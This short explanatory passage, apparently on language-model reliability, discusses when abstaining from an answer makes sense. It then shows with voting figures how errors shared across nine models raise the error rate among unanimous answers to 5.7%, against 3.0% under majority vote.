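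Abstaining makes sense when nobody can check the answer and a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer. It suits questions about facts the model had little chance to learn, such as a birthday that never appeared in its training text. Deciding when to abstain is difficult. Disagreement between answers helps detect inconsistent errors, but persistent and shared errors produce agreement.

If the nine models in the voting example with shared errors answer only when they are unanimous, they answer about 52% of the questions. These include the 3% of questions that mislead every model, so 5.7% of the answers they give are wrong, compared with 3.0% under a simple majority vote.
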